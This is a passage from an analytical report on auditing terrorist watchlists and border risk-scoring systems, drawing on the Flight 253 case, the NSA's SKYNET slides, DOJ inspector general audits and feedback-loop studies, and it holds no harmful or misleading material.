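| 18 November 2009 | His father tells US embassy officers in Nigeria that extremists in Yemen may be influencing his son |
| 20 November | The State Department sends the warning to intelligence and law enforcement officials |
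| 23 November | The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) enters him in TIDE, its database of known or suspected international terrorists |
| 16 December | He buys a return ticket from Lagos to Detroit |
| 24 December | He passes through security in Lagos and flies to Amsterdam |
| 25 December | He boards Flight 253. While it is in the air, CBP notices a State Department record of possible extremist ties and prepares to question him in Detroit |

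Replaying the watchlist matching from the day of the flight would correctly produce no match, because NCTC had decided that the information in TIDE was too weak to put him on the watchlist.

CBP's own assessment did flag him, but only after he had boarded. An auditor who counts every flag raised before landing would record this as a success. But a bomber has to be identified before boarding to keep the bomb off the plane, and an auditor using that deadline would record a miss.

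The data also need checking for leakage, which occurs when a test includes information the system could not have had at the time. Government files on Abdulmutallab must have grown enormously after his arrest, so a model with access to today's files would find him easily.

To replay a past attack, the auditor needs to know when each record reached the system, as well as when someone wrote it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found that the CIA did not circulate key reporting until after the attack. A replay of CBP's system should leave that reporting out even if it was written before the attack, but a replay of what the whole government could have known might include it.

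Knowledge of a past case can also leak into the targeting rules tested on it. Anyone who has written such a rule since 2009 has probably heard of Abdulmutallab, so a rule may find him only because its author remembered him.

Hindsight is harder to remove, because investigators know which name to look up. Officials told the committee that the relevant reports had been among thousands and that other threats had seemed more pressing. The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. A fair replay would run every passenger from the same period through the system and count how many others it flagged. For example, a rule that flags everyone with both a TIDE record and a US visa would have found Abdulmutallab, but whether it is a good rule depends on how many other people it would have stopped.

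The official response to the attack shows why this count matters. According to GAO, the number of US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List more than doubled, and the State Department revoked hundreds of visas. By May 2010 NCTC was receiving more watchlist nominations than it could process, and it took until October 2011 to clear nearly all of the backlog. GAO found that no organisation was routinely assessing whether the changes achieved their purpose across government. The new measures might have caught another attacker like Abdulmutallab, but the backlog could also have delayed listing somebody more dangerous.

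An auditor can learn almost nothing about a system's sensitivity from a single replay. If the system flags the one known attacker tested, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses no more than 95 per cent of such people. Known attackers are also an unrepresentative sample, because they became known by acting or by getting caught.

Replays are much better at showing where a process broke down. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because her computer profile had the wrong settings. A consular officer failed to find Abdulmutallab's visa, and the committee thought a search for near matches or by passport number would probably have found it. An overall error rate would not have revealed either problem, though a seeded test with misspelled names might have revealed the second.

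### Seven couriers and SKYNET's error rate

Several known cases help less than one might hope. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012, describes a model for finding al-Qaeda couriers through mobile phone records in Pakistan. A company selling traveller scores could easily quote figures like those in the slides, although SKYNET was not a border system.

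The NSA had seven phone identities that it attributed to known couriers. Analysts held out each one in turn and trained a model on the other six and on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. They checked how highly the model scored the held-out phone. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18 per cent.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false flags among the roughly 55 million phones that the NSA scanned, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*

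The small number of known couriers makes the error rate unreliable. If a model finds four of the seven, about half, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 18 to 90 per cent. The 0.18 per cent figure is just as unreliable. The analysts chose the cutoff that caught half of the couriers, so the figure is in effect the share of random phones that scored higher than the middle courier. If that person had travelled a little differently, the figure could have been several times higher or lower.

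The NSA later added training cases from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or about eight phones in 100,000. But the analysts had kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, and travel was one of the things the model scored. The new cases therefore partly reflected the analysts' ideas about how couriers travel.

The results table, which is easier to read in the ACLU's copy of the slides, *SKYNET*, includes a second measure that got worse. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With seven couriers, one in second place and another in fifth would be enough to produce the earlier figure, even if the other five were far down the list.

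The analysts also counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring. The first model's top 100 included one such phone, where 0.13 would be expected by chance. The slides present this as a sevenfold improvement, but it rests on a single phone. The later model's top 100 included six, which is less likely to be luck, but this shows only that the model picked out people whom analysts already wanted to watch.

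One slide names the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. He worked for Al Jazeera and had a TIDE record. A journalist who interviews militants might well travel much as their couriers do. If so, the model correctly detected courier-like travel, but in someone who was not a courier.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised SKYNET for having very few known terrorists to work with. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, he called the type of model a good one but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative. This criticism is much stronger than his other objection, quoted in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the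 same records. The slides describe holding each courier out of the training data, so that objection does not apply to the main test. Popular Science pointed out that outsiders do not know whether the NSA went on to refine the model, use it or drop it.

### Inferring the truth from several imperfect checks

Medical researchers often have several tests for a disease, none of them definitive. They can use a method called latent class analysis to estimate each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the results. In principle, an auditor could do the same with border checks.

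In the simplest case, two checks work independently and never raise a false alarm. Suppose there are 100 smugglers, of whom check A finds 40 and check B finds 30. A should then find 40 per cent of B's 30, which is 12. An auditor who does not know the total can work backwards from these counts. A found 12 of B's 30, so its sensitivity is about 40 per cent. The 40 smugglers A found are therefore about 40 per cent of the total, which makes the total about 100.

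Real checks do raise false alarms, which adds unknowns. With two checks there are five: the base rate, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. The results give only three independent proportions, so the auditor cannot solve for all five. With three checks there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions, which is just enough to solve for them but leaves no data to test the assumptions. The auditor can also apply two checks to two groups of travellers with different base rates, provided that each check works equally well in both groups.

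The basic method assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. B must be as likely to find the smugglers A missed as those A found, and the same must hold for false alarms about innocent travellers.

Border checks that share data break this assumption. Suppose that A and B again find 40 and 30 of the 100 smugglers, but both rely heavily on the same list, so 27 people turn up in both sets. Because A found 27 of B's 30, the auditor would conclude that A finds 90 per cent of all smugglers, and that there are about 44 in total. The two checks together found 43, so the auditor would report about one missed smuggler when there were 57.

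Several checks can miss the same attacker if they all rely on one list, as happened with Abdulmutallab in 2009. GAO explains that TSA, CBP and the State Department all screen people against records from the same watchlist. Once NCTC had decided not to list Abdulmutallab, every check against the list would clear him. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the State Department for relying on the intelligence agencies' watchlist decision when it had a duty to judge visa holders for itself. If a list misses 30 per cent of attackers, checking it three times still misses 30 per cent, whereas three independent checks with that same miss rate would together miss only 2.7 per cent.

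Statisticians can add terms to the model for shared mistakes, but these add more unknowns. Different versions of the model may then fit the data equally well yet give very different estimates of sensitivity. The problem is worse when the condition is rare, because nearly all positive results are false. The model may separate travellers well into two groups, but the supposed terrorists could be people with common names whom several checks confuse with somebody else.

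This method is more promising for forged passports. An electronic check of the chip and a specialist's examination of the paper rely on different evidence, so their mistakes should be less closely linked. A very good forgery may still get past both, and the auditor would then overestimate the share of forgeries that the checks find.

### Which claim each method can support

None of these methods can show whether a watchlist entry is justified, because that depends on the evidence in the person's file. The figures in the table come from the examples above.

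| Method | A claim it can support | What has to be true | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bounds | "The system finds at least 9 per cent of cases" | Unflagged travellers are at most a tenth as risky as flagged ones | Where in the range the true figure lies |
| Mansouri's bounds | "The average of this model's worst errors lies between these two values" | Γ is large enough, and every type of traveller has some chance of a check | How many attackers got through when the checks found none |
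| Seeded test | "The system misses fewer than about 5 per cent of cases of this kind" | The seeded cases are varied and resemble real ones | The miss rate for other kinds of case, or the number of false flags |
| Covert test | "Officers found 70 per cent of the test items" | The tests reflect normal working conditions | Whether officers search the right travellers |
| Replay | "With the data it had before boarding, the system would have flagged this man" | The auditor can restore the data and rules as they stood | The general miss rate |
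| Latent class analysis | "This check finds about 40 per cent of cases" | The checks make their mistakes independently, and the hidden group really is the one sought | How many people all the checks miss because they share a list |

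## Checking watchlist entries against their files

An auditor can check whether officials followed their own rules when they put someone on a watchlist, even if there is no way to find out which travellers are dangerous. The auditor needs a random sample of entries and access to the files behind them.

### Four questions for each entry

For every entry in the sample, the auditor asks:

1. Did the information available at the time meet the standard for listing?
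2. Does the file contain that information, or only a summary of it?
3. Is the entry current? The investigation may have ended, or the person may have died or obtained a new passport.
4. Does the entry identify one person? A common name without a date of birth could fit thousands.

An entry can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an informant names a man as a terrorist recruiter in 2015, and investigators clear him in 2018 but leave him on the list. His entry met the standard in 2015 and the file supports it, but it is out of date. A single error rate would count his entry the same as one that misspells a real suspect's middle name, so the auditor should publish a separate rate for each test.

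Random sampling works much better here than in the search for attackers, because faulty entries are probably far more common. If 40 of 400 randomly chosen people fail a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 7 to 13 per cent. On a list of 1.1 million people, that would be roughly 80,000 to 150,000.

The auditor must decide whether to sample people or records. A suspect with six aliases may have six records, so drawing records at random makes him six times as likely to be selected as someone with one record. US persons need a separate sample. They make up about half a per cent of the US terrorist watchlist, so a random sample of 400 people would include about two.

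A sample from the list can reveal people who should not be on it, but not people who were wrongly left off. To find those, the auditor has to start with another source, such as terrorism investigation files, and check whether each suspect is on the list.

### How names reach the list and leave it

According to GAO, nominations to the US list draw on information from law enforcement, intelligence agencies, embassies and foreign governments. The nominating agency reviews each nomination first. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) then reviews those linked to international terrorism, and the FBI reviews purely domestic ones. Finally, the Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, checks that the nomination identifies the person and establishes reasonable suspicion.

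To meet that standard, nominators must rely on "articulable intelligence or information", meaning something they can put into words rather than a hunch. They must weigh it in light of all the circumstances. Conduct "in aid" of terrorism also counts, which makes some files hard to judge. *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* (Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, 2023), a Brennan Center for Justice report, cites a federal court in Virginia that found it easy to imagine innocent conduct leading to a listing. For instance, a journalist might report on terrorism or a graduate student study Arabic abroad.

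Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez also write that nominators need only think a person might meet the criteria, even if they think the person probably does not. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about such a file, so the auditor should have two people judge each file separately and publish how often they agreed. Officials may not list someone solely because of race, religion, national origin or protected speech, but they may count these alongside other factors. The reviewers should record whether the other evidence would have been enough by itself.

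Some people are on the list without meeting the standard. Watchlist Exceptions have separate criteria, and the auditor should test those entries against them. The center has made other exceptions in bulk. After the failed airliner bombing of December 2009, it added groups of people because of connections to five undisclosed countries, according to a 2014 report that Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez cite. An auditor looking for evidence about each individual would have had to fail those entries.

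The agency that nominated someone must keep the entry accurate and request removal when the grounds no longer apply. Agencies must review their nominations of Americans every year, and the center must review all listed Americans twice a year. Neither the agencies nor the center publish how thorough these reviews are. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez conclude that the center mostly confirms that officials followed the procedure, without reassessing the underlying information.

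### Why a low rejection rate is ambiguous

In January 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that oversees US counterterrorism programmes, reported that the list contained about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons. The media figure of about 2 million may be a count of records rather than people.

Confusing identities with people can hide growth in the list. At the end of 2008 the list also held about 1.1 million entries, but those were identities, including aliases. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) gives the center's estimate that the list covered about 400,000 people at the time. If both counts of people are right, the number of people listed has nearly tripled since then.

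The Board also reported how many nominations the center turned down.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Additions accepted | 181,800 | 79,700 |
| Nominations rejected | 3,300 | 7,400 |
| Rejected, as a share of both | 1.8% | 8.5% |

The 1.8 per cent rejection rate could result from rubber-stamping or from careful nominations. Suppose agencies send 1,000 nominations and the center rejects 20. If only those 20 were bad, every new entry meets the standard. If 200 were bad and the center caught one in ten, 180 of the 980 new entries fall short of it. The rejection rate is 2 per cent in both cases. The rise to 8.5 per cent could likewise come from stricter review or from worse nominations.

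An auditor could tell these explanations apart by giving independent reviewers a mix of accepted and rejected files, with the center's decisions removed. If the reviewers approve nearly all the accepted files and few of the rejected ones, the center's review was probably sound. If they approve about the same share of each, the center's decisions had little to do with the standard.

Review of watchlist nominations may be weak. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez argue that agencies reward their staff for nominating people, and quote a former head of NCTC's terrorist identities directorate who described a "zero-tolerance approach" to missing a potential risk. An official who rejects a nomination may have to explain the decision to a Senate committee if that person later carries out an attack, but will probably never hear about a harmless person they accepted. These incentives make excessive listing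 likely, but measuring it requires checking the files.

### The Justice Department audits of 2007 to 2009

The US Justice Department's inspector general examined many of these files between 2007 and 2009. The figures are now out of date, but the audits are still among the best public examples of the method.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) tested 105 records that had already passed the center's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent. In 35 records, identifying details differed between databases. Seven had not reached every screening system that should have had them, and five gave officers the wrong handling instructions. Some records had more than one fault. The 38 per cent figure does not show how many of the people were innocent, because the auditors mainly tested whether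 the data were consistent, not whether the suspicion was reasonable.

A check of 15 records from a special review of the No Fly List found no errors, but with so few records the true error rate could have been as high as 18 per cent. In the special review, the center went back through all 71,872 No Fly records after the government issued guidance in July 2006 on how to apply the No Fly criteria. It decided that the list should shrink to 34,230, which means that more than half the records had been on the wrong list by the government's own reading of its criteria. The center recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee List and found that another 5,086 belonged on neither list.

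The center had also found 2,682 records in its database that it was not sending to any screening system. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reports that 2,118 of them should not have been on the watchlist, and eight needed to be nominated again. Border officers could not see any of these records, so travellers' complaints would probably never have exposed the problem.

Duplicate records caused a more dangerous kind of error. One person had two records, only one of which included the warning that the person was "armed and dangerous with violent tendencies." The center agreed with all 18 of the auditors' recommendations.

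The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008) found that NCTC had been treating some intelligence reports from the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the US office of Interpol as nominations, and creating records in those agencies' names. The agencies did not know this, so they never updated or removed the records. An auditor should ask the agency named in each sampled entry whether it recognises the entry as its own.

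For the 2009 report, auditors compared the watchlist with the case files of 216 terrorism investigations at the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis.

| What the auditors checked | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Had the FBI nominated every suspect it should have? | 216 | 32 cases (15%), with 35 people not nominated |
| Was the nomination on time? | 95 | 74 late (78%), taking 42 days on average |
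| Had agents added new passport numbers and similar details? | 12 | 8 had not (67%) |
| Had the FBI removed suspects after closing the case? | 85 | 61 removed late (72%), after 60 days on average; 7 still listed (8%) |

The same offices were leaving suspects off the list and keeping former suspects on it. The FBI listed some suspects late, and nine people with matching names tried to cross a US border before it did. Officials also encountered nine former suspects 13 times after the FBI should have removed them from the list. The causes were often mundane. One agent said he had forgotten the paperwork, and many agents on domestic cases did not know they had to nominate suspects for the list.

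The lateness rates depend on the deadline used. The FBI had no deadline for submitting removals, so the auditors applied its ten-working-day deadline for nominations. FBI officials also said the 24-hour target for headquarters to process a nomination was unrealistic. The average delays are therefore more informative than the lateness rates. Results from three offices also cannot be generalized to the whole FBI.

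The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General then searched the list itself for suspicious entries. It obtained 68,669 identities attributed to the FBI and found that 35 per cent, or nearly 24,000, had case codes that were outdated or unrelated to terrorism. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez describe this as 35 per cent of watchlist records containing outdated information, which is too broad because the figure covers only FBI identities. An outdated code is only a warning sign, since the person may still be under investigation.

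To find out, the auditors opened the files of 101 people with such codes at the three offices. The FBI was still investigating 39 of them or could otherwise justify keeping them on the list. It removed 59, who had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two of them were dead, and screening staff had encountered ten of them a total of 49 times. At that rate, about 14,000 of all 24,000 identities would be unjustified, or 20 per cent of the FBI's total. This is only a rough estimate, because the files came from three offices and one person can have several identities. An auditor who repeats the exercise should also open a sample of files for entries with ordinary codes, because an entry can look fine in the database even when its file doesn't justify it.

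Some entries seem to have had little supporting information from the start. FBI staff estimated that their fingerprint division had nominated about 50,000 military detainees since 2002, many from Afghanistan and Iraq. The staff said they were only passing on the Defense Department's decisions, while NCTC officials worried about how little information came with the nominations.

A further audit in March 2014 found some areas much improved. But according to Courthouse News, the FBI still took about 78 days to take people who were not under investigation off the watchlist after deciding they were no longer a threat.

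### Old entries and missing reports

Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* highlights the Board's 2025 finding that the government prioritises new terrorism information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate. This is understandable, but outdated entries accumulate. If 5 per cent of 1.1 million entries went out of date each year, staff would have to find and remove 55,000 a year just to keep the number of outdated entries from growing.

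The Board recommended regular reviews with a consistent method. It also wanted the government to assess whether adding "mitigating information" to the records would make them more accurate. The agencies did not let the Board explain the term, but it probably means facts that suggest a person is no threat. A file audit needs such facts too, because reviewers who see only the case against someone will usually find the suspicion reasonable.

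About a third of the 268 listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023 came off the list. But complaints can't replace a random sample, because people who complain may have unusually weak entries. The Board is also not well placed to follow up, because it lost all but one of its members in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

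Files can also be incomplete because police do not always report encounters. When police stop someone who may be on the list, they are supposed to call the center, which decides whether it is the same person. In January 2026 GAO reported that 12 of 26 law enforcement bodies it interviewed said officers did not do this consistently. GAO had picked four states partly because they had many encounters, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But an auditor should not treat a file without recent encounters as evidence that there were none. A missed call may also keep a new address or passport number out of the file. The FBI agreed to look into how consistently police report encounters.

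The *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025), a bill that Bennie Thompson introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require DHS to check each of its nominations for errors before submitting it. DHS would also have to review all its nominations of US persons every year and carry out random audits. Reviewers would check whether the information in each nomination was free from error and whether the person still met the criteria. DHS would have 24 hours to report a failure to the center and NCTC.

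Random audits are the right idea, but the bill has several weaknesses. It covers only nominations by DHS, not the FBI's. It sets no sample size. DHS's own intelligence office would do the auditing, and Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez say that this office has little leverage over the rest of the department. The annual report to Congress would have to give the number of corrections DHS requested but not the number of entries it reviewed, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this by requiring both numbers.

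### How name-matching errors arise and how to measure them

Even a correct entry can match a stranger with a similar name. GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006) explains that matching software looks for similar names as well as identical ones, to allow for misspellings and transcription errors. Looser matching finds more of the listed people but also flags more strangers. Incomplete entries make false matches harder to rule out, since a traveller's date of birth cannot clear her if the entry does not include one.

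A seeded test with altered names can measure both missed matches and false matches if it also includes ordinary bookings. Suppose the test uses 500 altered names and a million passengers who are not on the list. At a strict setting, the software matches 400 of the altered names and wrongly flags 100 passengers. At a looser setting, it matches 475 and wrongly flags 2,000. Loosening the match cuts the miss rate from 20 to 5 per cent but adds 1,900 false matches per million passengers. The agency needs both figures to decide sensibly whether the looser setting is worth using.

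Official figures usually show the share of possible matches that turn out to be the wrong person. GAO put it at about half of the tens of thousands of cases that agencies referred to the center up to January 2006. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that 43.4 per cent of more than 99,000 calls up to May 2007 involved the wrong person, and another 3.2 per cent were unresolved. The Board's figure in 2025 was 40 per cent.

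The earlier figures leave out every match that an airline or border officer cleared without calling the center, so the slow decline may not mean that matching improved. Suppose the software produces 1,000 possible matches, of which 100 are right. If officers clear 800 of the wrong ones by checking a date of birth and refer the other 200 cases, half of the referrals will be wrong. If they clear 850, only a third will be wrong. In both cases, 90 per cent of the original matches were wrong. GAO found that neither the agencies nor the airlines had figures readily available on the matches they cleared themselves, so nobody knew the total.

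An auditor should ask for a log that records every possible match as soon as the computer produces it. The auditor can then divide the number of wrong matches by the number of unlisted travellers to get the false-positive rate. That rate would have been tiny in 2005, when CBP alone handled about 431 million border crossings. But the same few people can account for many of the errors. In February 2006, CBP began adding notes to its database so that officers would stop intensively screening travellers whom they had already mistaken for someone on the list.

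### Whether the standard predicts harm

If every entry in the sample passes all four tests, the auditor has shown that officials apply the reasonable-suspicion standard correctly, but not that people who meet the standard are more likely to commit an attack than people who do not. A list based on an irrelevant criterion, such as the weekday someone was born, could do equally well if officials checked the birth certificates.

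Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez cite a former CIA agent and terrorism expert who said the government had never checked the validity of the indicators that can put someone on the No Fly List. They also point out that even a person with a propensity for violence will most likely never act on it. Just Security criticises the Board for avoiding the question of how to measure the watchlist's usefulness.

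An auditor could test the center's decisions by following the people it only just accepted and those it only just rejected, to see whether more of the first group later took part in terrorism. But there may be too few cases to compare. If one in 10,000 rejected nominees did so, the 7,400 nominations rejected in 2022 would produce less than one case on average.

Being on the list also changes what happens to people. Keeping an attacker off a plane may prevent the attack, which makes listed people look safer than they are. The extra searches they face also make them look more dangerous.

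## Finding feedback loops in the data

Extra searches of listed travellers can start a feedback loop, in which an agency's past decisions shape the data it uses for future ones. An auditor can look for such loops by tracing how each record came to exist, even without knowing which travellers are dangerous.

### How two identical routes come to look different

Suppose that 1 per cent of travellers on each of two routes carry contraband. Officers make 1,000 inspections a month, which they split arbitrarily in the first month, with 600 on the northern route and 400 on the southern one. The table compares two ways of planning the second month.

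| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 600 inspections, 6 finds | 400 inspections, 4 finds |
| Month 2, if inspections follow the share of finds | 600 inspections, 6 finds | 400 inspections, 4 finds |
| Month 2, if all inspections go to the route with more finds | 1,000 inspections, 10 finds | No inspections, no finds |

If inspections follow each route's share of finds, the north keeps producing 60 per cent of the finds, and every month's figures seem to justify the split. If all inspections go to the route with more finds, the southern smugglers disappear from the data, and their number could triple without changing the figures.

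Dividing finds by inspections gives 1 per cent on both routes, which shows the mistake in the 60 to 40 split. This check works only if the agency recorded the searches that found nothing and officers still inspect both routes.

### The urn model and its correction

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the problem mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They studied software that sends police patrols to areas with many recorded crimes, but the same reasoning applies to border routes.

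In a simple model of policing, an urn holds one red ball for each crime recorded in area A and one black ball for each crime recorded in area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer patrols the matching area. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. An area with more recorded crimes therefore gets more patrols, which produce more recorded crimes.

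If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends only on chance and the starting balls. This level is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. With six red balls and four black ones, the final share averages 60 per cent across runs, but 95 per cent of runs end between about 30 and 86 per cent. With 600 red and 400 black, the range is about 57 to 63 per cent. A longer history therefore makes the original mistake more likely to persist.

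If the rates differ even slightly, say 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. If both areas start with 100 recorded crimes, the same model implies that B's share of the records reaches 60 per cent only after roughly 134,000 patrols. When the true rates are close, an auditor should probably worry more about an old imbalance that never fades than about patrols suddenly shifting to one area.

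Feedback loops distort results sooner when the areas being compared differ more. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and let old records gradually drop out. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7 per cent of their time in the area with more crime, out of two, but the simulation moved towards sending all patrols there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. Border agencies have less of this outside information, because smuggling seldom has a victim who calls the police.

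The correction is to discard a larger share of the records from the area with more patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the analyst drops each crime found there with a probability of 90 per cent, and each crime found in B with a probability of 10 per cent. For the two border routes, the analyst would keep 40 per cent of the six northern finds and 60 per cent of the four southern ones, an average of 2.4 for each. Inverse-probability weighting, described earlier for random checks, corrects the same bias without discarding records. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn appeared to settle at the right share.

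Like any such weighting, the correction cannot correct the estimate for a route that officers have stopped inspecting. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work otherwise, for instance if officers search harder in some places than in others.

In the urn model, the ideal is to patrol in proportion to crime. A border agency may instead want as many seizures as possible, which gives it a reason to put every officer on the 11 per cent route. That could be right for a while, but smugglers can change routes, and the agency would have no way of noticing.

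### From a roadside record to a border stop

A record of one stop can lead to another stop, and a lawsuit in Maine describes in unusual detail how this might happen. The account below comes from Protect Democracy's *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the legal group filed for four people who had observed immigration agents or were married to someone who had.

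On 20 January 2026, Polyxenia Pantos stopped for about five minutes to watch and photograph agents at work. Pantos was driving a car that belonged to their spouse, Carlyn Williams. That afternoon a caller who said he was from DHS warned Williams that people who did this might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. In March the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's own car, and a CBP officer held them for about an hour. He asked Williams about the registration and number plate of the car she had left at home.

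The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has repeatedly denied running a database of domestic terrorists. For *ICE denies having a protester database*, Joffe-Block (2026) obtained a letter to Congress from the then acting director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS. He denied that ICE had a database of protesters, but wrote that information about people whom officers encounter and do not arrest "is treated as an official government record".

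In October the plaintiffs presented evidence they had obtained from the government. According to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), the agent who phoned Williams had classified her in an investigative database. The public version of the motion blacks out the classification, but IBTimes UK's *ICE Agents Reportedly Tagged Protest Observers as a 'Threat to Law Enforcement'* (2026) gives the wording in its headline. The plaintiffs ask the court to archive her records in ICM, a case management system that the data company Palantir built for investigators, and in TECS, CBP's lookout system.

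| Step | How well supported it is |
|---|---|
| ICE keeps information on some people it does not arrest | ICE admits it |
| Photos from a face-recognition app that agents use in the field stay in the Automated Targeting System for 15 years | The complaint attributes this to government records |
| An agent classified Williams in an investigative database | The plaintiffs say government evidence shows it, but the public cannot see most of that evidence |
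| That record caused the border stop | The plaintiffs allege it, and the question about the absent car supports them |
| The record raised a risk score | No public evidence |
| The border stop will lead to more stops | No public evidence |

In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) concludes from the court records that ICE's data on individuals can feed CBP's screening. That seems a fair reading, and it is important because CBP also uses the Automated Targeting System to assess travellers. But a lookout that prompts an officer to stop someone is different from a score that a model calculates. So far, the case supports only the first half of a feedback loop, in which a record leads to a stop. For a full loop, that stop would also have to make a further stop more likely.

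DHS calls the case meritless, according to IBTimes UK. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a government lawyer told the court in March that a records review had found no data on two other plaintiffs, Colleen Fagan and Elinor Hilton. This does not contradict the October motion, which alleges that the agent tried and failed to create a record on Hilton. The public cannot check much of this because many filings are sealed or heavily redacted, including the government's reasons for keeping them secret, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).

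Some observers also say they lost Global Entry, CBP's programme of faster processing for low-risk travellers. The AI Incident Database's *Immigration enforcement observers* lists a woman near Minneapolis who reportedly lost it three days after an agent stopped her car and addressed her by name. The timing suggests a link between the stop and the loss but does not prove one. Losing the status could start a feedback loop even without a risk score, because travellers in ordinary inspection have more contact with officers, and each contact can produce a new record.

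### Visa refusals as evidence against a nationality

From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, and officials scrutinised the red ones more closely. Nationality affected the rating, and the department kept its list of higher-risk nationalities secret. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, took the Home Office to court. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced itself, because refusing applicants from a country helped to justify a high-risk rating for later applicants from there. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the court could hear the case, so the court never established how strong the loop was. The department did not accept the allegations but promised a redesign.

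This kind of loop is harder to correct than the one on the smuggling routes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants from each of two countries fail to meet the visa rules. Officials refuse 10 per cent of applications from the country rated green. They are more suspicious of applicants from the country rated red and refuse 20 per cent of their applications, half of them wrongly. At the next review, the red country's refusal rate is twice as high, so the rating looks justified.

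Dividing refusals by applications does not help here, because the refusal rates themselves differ, at 20 and 10 per cent. The rating can influence a refusal, because the official sees it before deciding, but it cannot change whether a traveller is carrying cocaine. Reweighting the data as in the urn model would not correct this error. An auditor could instead remove the colour ratings from a random sample of files, have other officials decide them again, and compare the results. This would measure the effect of the colours but not of any prejudice about nationality, because the reviewers would still see the applicant's nationality in most files.

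Less is known about the tools that came later. Open Rights Group lists one called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases and another that marks possible sham marriages with a red or green light. It argues that such tools reproduce bias, which is plausible, but whether they contain a feedback loop depends on which outcomes the Home Office uses to update them. If it investigates mostly couples marked red and later updates the marriage tool with the sham marriages it found, couples marked green will look more honest than they are. If it never updates the tool, old bias may persist but will not grow in this way.

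### Encounters that strengthen a watchlist entry

Agencies can add details from border encounters, such as a new address or a travelling companion, to a watchlist entry. This can help officers identify the right person, but it can also make a weak entry look well supported.

Suppose officials put a man on a watchlist because of one informant's tip. Over three years, border officers stop him 12 times, find nothing and write a report each time. His file now contains 13 documents, and a hurried reviewer may take its size as a sign of risk, even though every report exists only because of the tip.

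Entries can also support each other. Suppose officials list the man's colleague for travelling with a suspected terrorist, then add to the man's entry that he associates with a listed person. Each listing now seems to confirm the other, though both rest on the same informant.

To check for this, an auditor can remove every document that exists only because the person was already on the list, then ask whether the rest meets the standard of reasonable suspicion. A discovery made during a stop may still be good evidence. If officers found bomb-making instructions in the man's luggage, the auditor should put that document back but still leave out the fact that they stopped him 12 times.

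### Tracing where each label came from

A label is a recorded outcome that a model learns from. The auditor should take a sample of labels and find out, for each one, why the traveller was checked and who decided the outcome. These invented examples show why both matter.

| Label | Why officials checked | Who or what decided the outcome | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine found in a random check | Chance | A laboratory test | Use it |
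| Cocaine found after a high score | The score | A laboratory test | Use it, but correct for the extra searches |
| Visa refused after a red rating | Every application gets a decision | An official who had seen the rating | Do not use it as proof of risk |
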